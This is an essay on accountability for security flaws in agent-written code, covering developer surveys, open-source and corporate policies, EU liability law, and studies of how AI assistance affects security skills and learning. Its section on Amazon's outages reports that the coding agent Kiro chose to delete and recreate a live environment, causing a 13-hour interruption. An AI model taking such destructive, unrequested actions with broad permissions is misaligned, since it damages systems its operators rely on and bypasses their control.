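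The colleague who approved the invoice change could easily end up in this position. Their name is on the approval, but they may have had no say over how many other changes were waiting. Before blaming them, the shop should ask whether they had time to find the flaw and could have held the change back without penalty.

### Four positions on who should answer

#### The submitter owns every line

Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, analyzed what four well-known programmers wrote in 2025 about working with agents. All four kept responsibility for the result, but they differed on what that required.

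Armin Ronacher wrote, "I still treat every line as my responsibility." Mitchell Hashimoto insisted on a thorough manual review before release and discarded an agent's fix if he couldn't understand it. Simon Willison wanted proof that the code worked and called it "a dereliction of duty" to leave colleagues with large, untested changes. Peter Steinberger read little of the code but kept track of how the whole system fitted together.

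Ronacher's and Hashimoto's standards would have required the developer to read the comparison and ask where the customer number came from. Willison's would have required them at least to try downloading another customer's invoice. Steinberger's approach would probably not have helped, because the design was right and the flaw was in one line.

Making the submitter answer for a vulnerability gives the team one person to go to, usually the one who knows most about the request. It also discourages people from passing on code they haven't checked. But it can't make a developer recognize a flaw they have never heard of. The four programmers are also established engineers describing how they choose to work, and a junior employee may be less free to refuse a task or spend another day on it.

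#### The author and the reviewer share responsibility

*Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) describes code review as a long-standing way to distribute responsibility within a team. The reviewer's job was to look for what the developer had missed, so approval has to carry some responsibility.

Sharing responsibility can also lead each person to rely on the other. The developer may expect the reviewer to find any mistakes, while the reviewer assumes that the developer has tested the access check. It helps to make each person answer for something specific. The developer could be responsible for writing down the access rule and testing it, and the reviewer for trying to break it.

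An AI reviewer can't take a share of the responsibility, because it can't compensate anyone or face consequences. Its approval might partly excuse the colleague if the team had good evidence that it catches faulty access checks. But in Airbnb's tests, the best model found only about half of the vulnerabilities in pull requests, so the colleague had little reason to rely on its approval instead of reviewing the code themselves.

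#### The organization answers because it set the pace and the tools

The shop's managers decided which tools to use, how many changes each reviewer handled and whether access checks needed a specialist. If six minutes was the usual time for a review, most competent colleagues would probably have missed the flaw too, and disciplining this reviewer would do little to prevent another leak.

This position fits Elish's concern, but it can excuse too much. If the shop required developers to test every access check with a second customer's account, and the developer ignored the rule despite having time to follow it, the developer deserves blame. The position can also leave nobody responsible, so a named person with authority over staffing and deadlines has to answer for them.

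#### The tool's maker bears part of the responsibility

Product liability law rests partly on the idea that a maker can prevent harm more easily than the people who use its product. Trusting a customer number sent by the browser is a well-known mistake, and the agent's maker could train the agent to avoid it, which would benefit everyone who uses the agent. The maker also earns money from the agent.

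How much blame the maker deserves depends on what it promised. A company that sold the AI reviewer as a reliable check on permissions would deserve more blame than one that told customers to test the results themselves. Either way, the shop released the code and was the only party that could test it with real accounts.

Blaming one of these parties doesn't have to reduce the blame on the others. Even if the maker should have trained the agent better, the developer should still have tested the access check with a second account. The shop's managers probably deserve the most blame if six-minute reviews of access checks were normal. The developer deserves more if they knew how to test the check and had time to do so.

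### Where practitioners place accountability

Ververs and colleagues also surveyed 242 people, mostly software developers, in August and September 2026. Almost all respondents, whether or not they used agents, agreed that developers must be held accountable for an agent's mistakes. The researchers asked the 171 respondents who used agents at least monthly to say who should do various tasks.

| Task | Human, alone or mainly | Both about equally | Agent, alone or mainly |
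|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Defining what counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps, risks and problems | 36% | 28% | 36% |

Most respondents wanted a person to make the final decision, but were much more willing to let an agent do the review that informs it. A developer who works this way is responsible for a decision based partly on the agent's review of the code. In the same survey, 36% of agent users said they trusted their AI tools more than themselves for many tasks.

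The researchers do not treat their sample as representative, because they recruited through LinkedIn and their own contacts, and 63% of the participants who gave a country worked in Germany. Nearly all participants thought developers must answer for agents' mistakes, but this does not establish how much developers' employers should answer for.

Between December 2024 and November 2025, Dorner and colleagues surveyed 100 developers at five companies, including SAP and Ericsson, about the future of code review in general, and many respondents brought up AI. Some expected people to keep reviewing AI-written code partly to protect the company from lawsuits. That motive could make reviews less useful if a company comes to value the recorded approval more than the search for flaws.

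In a survey by Dorner and colleagues, one respondent expected to review the code "and also the AI review of the code." The researchers warn that developers may remain formally accountable while it becomes less clear who has the authority to judge the code. They did not count how many respondents raised each concern, so the survey can't show how common these views are.

### Rules on ownership and disclosure

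Treude and Baltes reviewed nine policies and statements by project maintainers, seven of which named accountability as a problem. Projects have responded with very different rules.

The Linux kernel project allows AI-assisted code but makes a person answer for it. Under the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, agents "MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags." A contributor uses this tag to certify the right to submit the code under the project's license, not to promise that the code is secure. The policy also requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take "full responsibility for the contribution." An AI assistant that finds a bug must never send the report itself.

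Disclosing the use of an AI tool is a separate duty from answering for the code. The documentation for Linux kernel 7.1 asked contributors to name the agent and model in an "Assisted-by" tag. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, also in the kernel documentation, applies when a tool wrote a meaningful part of a contribution, such as a new function. Disclosure can help a reviewer decide where to look, but the submitter remains responsible for the code.

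The policy grew out of a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), Sasha Levin, who pushed for it there, promised a written document but did not commit to enforcing it.

Gentoo, a version of Linux maintained by volunteers, took a stricter approach in April 2024, when its council voted to forbid any contribution made with the help of AI language tools, citing copyright, ethical and quality concerns. Under such a ban, a contributor who submits agent-written code has clearly broken the rules. But the ban is hard to enforce because the code may look like anyone else's and people can hide how they wrote it, as curl's maintainers found when they asked about AI use.

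Other projects fall in between. Treude and Baltes report that the project behind LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools, bans "agents that take action in our digital spaces without human approval." The Rust language project accepts AI-generated changes only if contributors disclose them and the changes are "noncritical" and well tested, among other conditions.

Companies can also set rules for who must review a change. After an outage in December 2025, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access," where production means the live systems that customers use.

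| Rule | Who answers | Effect in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | The human submitter | The developer takes full responsibility, whatever the reviewers did |
| Gentoo | Anyone who submits AI-assisted work breaks the rule | The developer is at fault even if the code is sound |
| Rust | The contributor must disclose, and the change must be noncritical | An access check would probably not qualify |
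| Amazon | Not stated in the published wording | A colleague must be involved before anyone gets access to live systems |

A company should be careful about copying the kernel's rule. An outside contributor can decline to submit code they don't understand, but an employee whose manager chose the agent and set the deadline has less choice. Giving that employee "full responsibility" would make them answer for the manager's decisions too. The shop could keep the developer responsible for testing the access check and make the manager responsible for allowing enough time.

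### The Amazon outages

The December outage became public through a dispute over who was to blame. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that engineers at the cloud business Amazon Web Services (AWS) had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system. According to GeekWire, the newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter, who said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment." This interrupted the system for 13 hours.

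Amazon confirmed the interruption but attributed it to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI." It said the outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers asked about it. None of the reports describes a security breach or a data leak.

The newspaper also reported a second outage. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false," and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

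In its reply, Amazon doesn't dispute that Kiro deleted the environment, but points out that the same access problem could have arisen with any tool or with a person working by hand. That is a good reason to count the access controls as a cause. The agent's decision could also be a cause, because someone with the same permissions might have chosen a less drastic repair.

"User error" also doesn't specify whose error it was. An engineer may have given Kiro too much access, or someone else may have set up the engineer's permissions badly. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the agents had the same level of permissions as human operators and that AWS did not require peer review until after the incidents. If so, the company had left out a safeguard it later thought worthwhile.

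Managers may have added to the pressure. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that they had set a goal of 80% weekly use and were closely tracking adoption. Nobody has shown that the goal or the tracking led to the outage, but they make it harder to treat the decision to use the agent as one engineer's free choice.

The evidence on both sides has weaknesses, since the newspaper's sources were anonymous and Amazon has a reason to protect the reputation of Kiro, which it sells. The best-supported account is that an agent with excessive permissions deleted something it should have left alone and the company's safeguards did not stop it.

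#### The retail outages of March 2026

A similar dispute followed in March, when Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. According to the *Financial Times*, an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone removed the reference before a meeting about them.

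Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems had let one engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon's account is more complete than "user error" alone because it includes the company's systems. Whoever should have updated the wiki might also share some responsibility.

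Fortune (2026) repeats a report that Amazon planned to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Such a rule could mean that access checks are reviewed by people more likely to spot a flaw. But if each senior engineer had dozens of changes to approve, they could take the blame for flaws they had no time to find.

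### What EU law requires

Two new EU laws put duties on software makers. Both deal mainly with the company that supplies a product, and neither has a separate standard for agent-written code.

#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must assess security risks, release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, which is normally at least five years. They must also take care when using other people's components in a product.

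Most of the act applies from December 11, 2027, but the reporting duties began on September 11, 2026. Once a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Fines for breaching the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

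The act generally doesn't cover ordinary websites, so it might not apply if customers can download invoices only through the shop's site. If the shop also offers a phone app that fetches invoices through the same server code, that code could count as part of the app. The shop would then probably have to report the leak under the act. It could not excuse the flaw by saying an agent wrote the comparison.

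#### The Product Liability Directive

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It explicitly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that the product was defective.

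The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. The attacker in the invoice case copied data without destroying it, and according to the directive's introduction, a privacy breach alone does not trigger liability. Customers would probably have a stronger claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which lets people seek compensation for financial and non-financial harm.

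The shop could not avoid a GDPR claim just by blaming the developer, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in April 2024 that a company doesn't escape liability merely because someone working under its authority made the mistake.

It is less clear whether the agent's maker would be liable. The directive can make the supplier of a defective component liable, but the shop's website contains code the agent wrote, not the agent itself, and the directive's introduction excludes "the mere source code of software" from the definition of a product. Courts will have to decide how these provisions apply to code that an agent writes for a customer.

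#### What remains unsettled for individual engineers

Neither law covers how a company should divide blame among its employees. An engineer employed by the shop is not normally the manufacturer, although a freelancer who sells software under their own name may be. Both laws largely exempt people who contribute to free software outside a business, so the kernel's "full responsibility" is mainly a project rule rather than a source of liability under them.

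Whether an employer can recover its losses from an employee depends on national law and the contract. German courts, for example, generally protect employees who were slightly careless, divide the loss in cases of ordinary negligence, and may make employees pay most or all of it for gross negligence. It is hard to say how a court would classify a reviewer who approved an agent's access check after six minutes. The answer could depend on what the employer had told reviewers to do and how much time it gave them.

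An employer can also discipline someone without going to court. Settling expectations before a leak would be fairer. If the shop had a written rule that developers must test access checks with a second customer's account, it would be clear what the developer had failed to do. A record of how many changes the colleague had to review that day would help show whether they spent only six minutes on this one because they were careless or because they had no more time.

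## Keeping security knowledge in the team

A reviewer with plenty of time can still approve the faulty invoice check if they don't know that anyone can change the customer number a browser sends. Developers have usually learned such things by writing code, making mistakes and being corrected by colleagues. When agents write most of the code, experienced developers get less of this practice, as Bainbridge warned about automation in general. Newcomers may never get much of this practice.

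Reviewers also need to know their own system. Peter Naur argued in 1985 that a program's developers share a "theory" of it, an understanding of how it works and why, and that once that team breaks up, nobody can modify the program intelligently. At the web shop, perhaps only the developer who designed the password reset knows why the code keeps used tokens for a day, and if an agent made that choice, possibly nobody does.

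A team may not notice for years that it is losing security knowledge. Its experienced developers can review agents' work using what they learned earlier, so the reviews may seem fine until those developers leave.

### When security becomes a matter for review

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and AI tools between November 2025 and January 2026, then watched 14 of them code. The participants used Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google, and chose a task similar to their usual work: writing code that lets users update their profiles, setting up a new project, or fixing an upload function that sometimes put files in the wrong user's folder. The instructions did not mention security.

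None of the 14 participants mentioned security in their first prompt, although one passage in the paper puts the number at 12. They had just discussed security in an interview, and some had named the relevant vulnerabilities. One participant said, "I used to think through edge cases more." Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI tools move security thinking from writing code to reviewing it.

This would matter less if the participants had then reviewed the code for security, but only two noticed a problem that the task had not pointed out. One saw that the profile code trusted a user number in the request, so anyone could change another person's profile. The invoice leak involved the same mistake, and the task had made it easy to make by listing the user number among the data the browser would send. The other asked the agent at the end whether any security concerns remained, and learned that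 attackers could overload the service. The remaining 12 either did not review for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. One of these 12 said they would not have accepted the same result at work.

The researchers grouped participants by when they started their careers. Six started before AI coding tools were common, four while the tools were spreading, and five from 2024 onward. In the interviews, more experienced participants named vulnerabilities more precisely, while juniors more often described security as something to catch in review. One of the six people in the earliest group who did the coding task noticed an unstated problem, as did one of the four in the middle group. None of the four in the latest group who did the task noticed one.

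Bappy and colleagues infer that experience does not reliably predict how securely people work with AI, but the groups are too small to support this. The groups also overlapped in experience. Two people in the earliest group reported only two years of work, which is hard to reconcile with a start before 2022. Nobody had worked for more than five years, so we can't infer from the study how engineers with decades of practice would have done.

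Participants also disagreed about who was responsible for security. One said, "If something is insecure, that's on me." Another was unsure, and a third said, "That's what code review is for." Relying on review is risky if the reviewers have had as little practice as the author. Participants' statements did not always match their actions. The participant who asked the agent about remaining concerns had also said, "If the feature isn't working, nothing else matters."

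The study of fifteen people shows that an engineer can know about a vulnerability and still not ask the agent to prevent it, but the sample is too small to show how common this is. The study also can't show that AI caused it, because nobody coded without AI, and the claim that developers used to think about security earlier depends on their memories. The researchers say that AI does not erode security knowledge, but they met each participant only once and did not test that knowledge.

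### How juniors learn alongside agents

In *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) studied ten junior engineers with up to a year of experience and ten seniors with at least five years, in the summer of 2025. The juniors had 30 minutes to fix three bugs in an unfamiliar web application with Cursor's agent, and five of them fixed all three. Afterward, half of the juniors rated their understanding of the code at 2 out of 5, and none rated it 5. The juniors' average confidence in coding without AI fell from 3.9 to 3.3, though ten people doing one short task can't show a lasting change.

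The seniors said they had learned by breaking things and reading a lot of code, until they could guess where a problem might be. One complained that juniors now report that something doesn't work without suggesting why. Juniors liked finishing tasks faster and working on a wider range of them, but some were uneasy about code they did not understand. One said they had no idea why code with their name on it worked.

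#### What seniors expect of juniors and agents

In *From Correctness to Collaboration*, Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025) asked 15 experienced engineers at a large technology company what they expected of junior developers and of AI agents. The engineers wanted much the same from both, including readable code that follows the team's standards. But they expected juniors to improve by asking questions and learning from code review, and saw agents as tools that need continual guidance. Both tend to do exactly what a request says without considering the wider consequences. The engineers expected juniors to grow out of this, but saw it as a technical limitation in agents.

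A senior engineer's correction can be more useful when a junior wrote the code than when an agent did. If the senior explains that the invoice check must use the logged-in account, the junior might catch that mistake in a later review. If the senior tells only the agent, the lesson may be lost when the session ends.

Teams can write such lessons down. Dong and colleagues also examined 91 sets of instructions that engineers had written for an agent, and in some of them the engineers asked it to record its mistakes. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers and found that they were learning new skills with AI while documenting their own unwritten knowledge to guide it. New colleagues can read these notes too, which helps preserve knowledge of the system. But reading a rule about invoices won't necessarily teach a junior to recognize the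 same problem in a different feature.

#### Asking the agent instead of a colleague

Ribeiro, Gama and Jackson (2026) interviewed 13 software professionals at four companies for *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI* and report that developers increasingly ask AI questions they would once have asked a colleague. Some participants valued the independence, and one intern was glad to take up less of their colleagues' time. Others thought people were learning less from each other. These are individual impressions, since the researchers did not observe the teams at work.

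An agent helps a junior whose colleagues are busy. One junior interviewed by Feng and colleagues said that seniors often had no time for a thorough review. Juniors can also ask an agent basic questions without worrying about bothering anyone.

Suppose a junior developer at the web shop asks how to check that a customer owns an invoice. The agent can explain this well, but a colleague might add that support staff open invoices through a separate page, which needs its own check. The junior did not know to ask about that page, and the agent may not mention it. The colleague also learns that the junior is unsure about access checks, and can review their next change more closely.

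For *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026), Xing, Feng and colleagues interviewed 15 mentors and organizers in Google Summer of Code, which pairs newcomers with open-source projects, in June and July 2026. Many said they could now tell less about what newcomers understood from their code and proposals. One mentor chose an applicant whose proposal looked right, then found that the applicant could not use Git, the standard tool for tracking code changes. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and received an AI-generated answer.

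The mentors spent more time checking work and less time teaching. One organization withdrew from the program because it could not keep up. The researchers did not interview any newcomers, so the study shows what mentors could no longer see, but not how much the newcomers had learned.

### A randomized trial of learning with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them, which interviews can't establish. The participants were 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. A reviewer needs similar knowledge of concurrent operations to work out what happens when two requests use the same password-reset link at the same moment.

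Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. It could see their code and write complete solutions, but it was not an agent. Everyone was told to complete two tasks as fast as they could, within 35 minutes, and then took a quiz without AI.

Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the research, reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference is large by either figure and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01).

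The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell when code is wrong and why. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which probably helped them learn. They averaged about 25 minutes, compared with 23 for the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. But four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

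More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, and the group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. So even experienced developers may learn less about an unfamiliar tool when AI helps them use it.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and identified six ways of using the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
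|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Relied on it to debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

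The people who asked for explanations or about concepts scored much higher than those who relied on the assistant for code or debugging. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the high scorers may already have been more skilled or more curious. The 86% average comes from only two people. The ten people in the last two rows did about as well as the group without AI, so there is little sign that they learned more with the assistant than they would have alone.

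The quiz came straight after the tasks, so we don't know whether the gap would last. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because people spend less time working out what to ask. That seems plausible for developers who accept whatever the agent writes. Those who plan the work and question the result might learn more, but the trial tested neither case.

### Trials and studies since January 2026

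*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested coding agents with students in a study of about two hours. The agents made the students more productive but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. This supports Shen and Tamkin's concern in a setting closer to current practice, though students in a short study may behave differently from employees who will have to maintain the code.

How the AI helps also seems to matter. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a preregistered trial in which 54 learners used an ordinary assistant, an AI teacher that withheld complete solutions, or a system that also withheld them but let learners run and debug their own code. Learners using the third system improved most, whether their starting scores were high or low. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether any version was better than learning unaided. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports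 that feedback on people's own thinking made them hand less of it over to AI assistants, but this does not prove that they learned more.

Some longer-term evidence comes from *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), which followed 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and compared their practice records with entry to two major contests that ban AI. The results suggest that the contests' qualifying rounds admit people who use AI alongside practice and exclude those who use it in place of practice. However, Yao could not assign people to use AI in one way or the other. Both kinds of user can produce equally good work with AI, so a team may need to see what they can do without it to tell them apart.

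*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments repeatedly find that people perform better with AI but are no better, or even worse, at working alone afterward. It also cautions that nobody has shown AI to be eroding learning on a large scale. Usage data record what people produce with AI but not which skills they are gaining or losing. Likewise, the web shop can't tell from its count of merged pull requests whether its juniors are becoming better reviewers.

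### Ways to keep security knowledge

Teams could have people do some security work without an agent, explain agent-written code to colleagues, write threat models, or practice finding planted flaws. None of the studies here tested whether any of these practices helps a team catch more vulnerabilities, but some provide indirect evidence.

| Practice | Closest evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
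| Security work without an agent | Shen and Tamkin's trial, where people without AI learned more | Whether this holds for security, and how long it lasts |
| Explaining agent-written code | Mentors' experience, and two high scorers in the trial who questioned the AI about its code | Whether explaining it to a colleague improves later reviews |
| Written threat models | No test in these studies | Whether writing them improves people's reviews |
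| Exercises with planted flaws | The silent-defect experiment, where people did better after seeing their results | Whether the improvement carries over to real changes |

#### Working without an agent

A junior at the web shop could write by hand the code that creates and cancels reset tokens, then compare it with an agent's version. The task is small and raises questions that matter in later reviews, such as what happens when someone uses a reset link twice.

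When a junior writes code without the agent, a colleague still has to review it. In the trials of code security, people working without AI also made serious mistakes, and a junior who stores tokens unsafely won't learn from it unless somebody points it out. The team also has to allow extra time for this work, because a junior with a tight deadline will have good reason to turn the agent back on.

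#### Explaining the code

Feng and colleagues propose "Prompt & Code Reviews," in which a junior describes the problem, picks out two or three important prompts and explains the chosen solution in their own words. They did not test the full practice, but five seniors each looked at the work and prompts of two juniors, spending 12 minutes on each junior. The seniors could see, for example, where a junior had kept prompting without reading the answers. One senior objected that examining prompts was like questioning someone's use of Stack Overflow.

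Talking with contributors about their code may be more useful than reading their prompts. One Google Summer of Code mentor asks contributors to explain why they chose an approach and how they tested it. Xing and colleagues favor such questions because mentors can use them to check a contribution and teach at the same time. Asking in person is better, since a written answer may come from an AI.

The web shop could make this conversation part of its 30-minute reviews of security-relevant changes. The colleague should read the code first, so that a confident explanation doesn't distract them from a flaw. For the invoice download, the colleague could ask the junior to point to the line that stops one customer from opening another's invoice. If the junior can't find it, either they don't understand the code or the check is missing.

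#### Writing threat models

A threat model describes what a system needs to protect, who might attack it and how, and what should stop them. For a feature that lets customers download invoices, it could note that any customer can alter a request, so the server must check that the invoice belongs to the logged-in account. A new reviewer could use it to learn what the feature must never allow, even after the original developer has left.

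An agent can write a plausible threat model in seconds, but the team may learn little from it. The developers could write their own first and then ask the agent what they missed. They also need to update the threat model when the feature changes. If the shop later lets accountants download invoices for several customers, the old rule about who may open an invoice will be wrong.

#### Practicing on planted flaws

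Reviewers can go months without learning that they missed a vulnerability, but an exercise can show them within an hour. Participants in the silent-defect experiment improved after seeing their results, but the experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so part of the improvement may have come from getting used to the tasks.

One engineer in the study by Bappy and colleagues said that capture-the-flag exercises, in which people attack deliberately vulnerable systems, had helped them recognize flaws in AI-written code. Two engineers noticed an unstated problem in the coding sessions, and this engineer was not one of them, though a single session is a poor test of what someone has learned.

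The web shop could build exercises from its own mistakes, for instance by restoring the faulty customer-number check in a practice copy of the invoice code. Juniors would look for the flaw without AI, try to exploit it and then repair it. A few weeks later, they could review a different feature with the same kind of flaw, such as a page for changing delivery addresses. If they find it there, they have learned to recognize that kind of flaw as well as where the old bug was.
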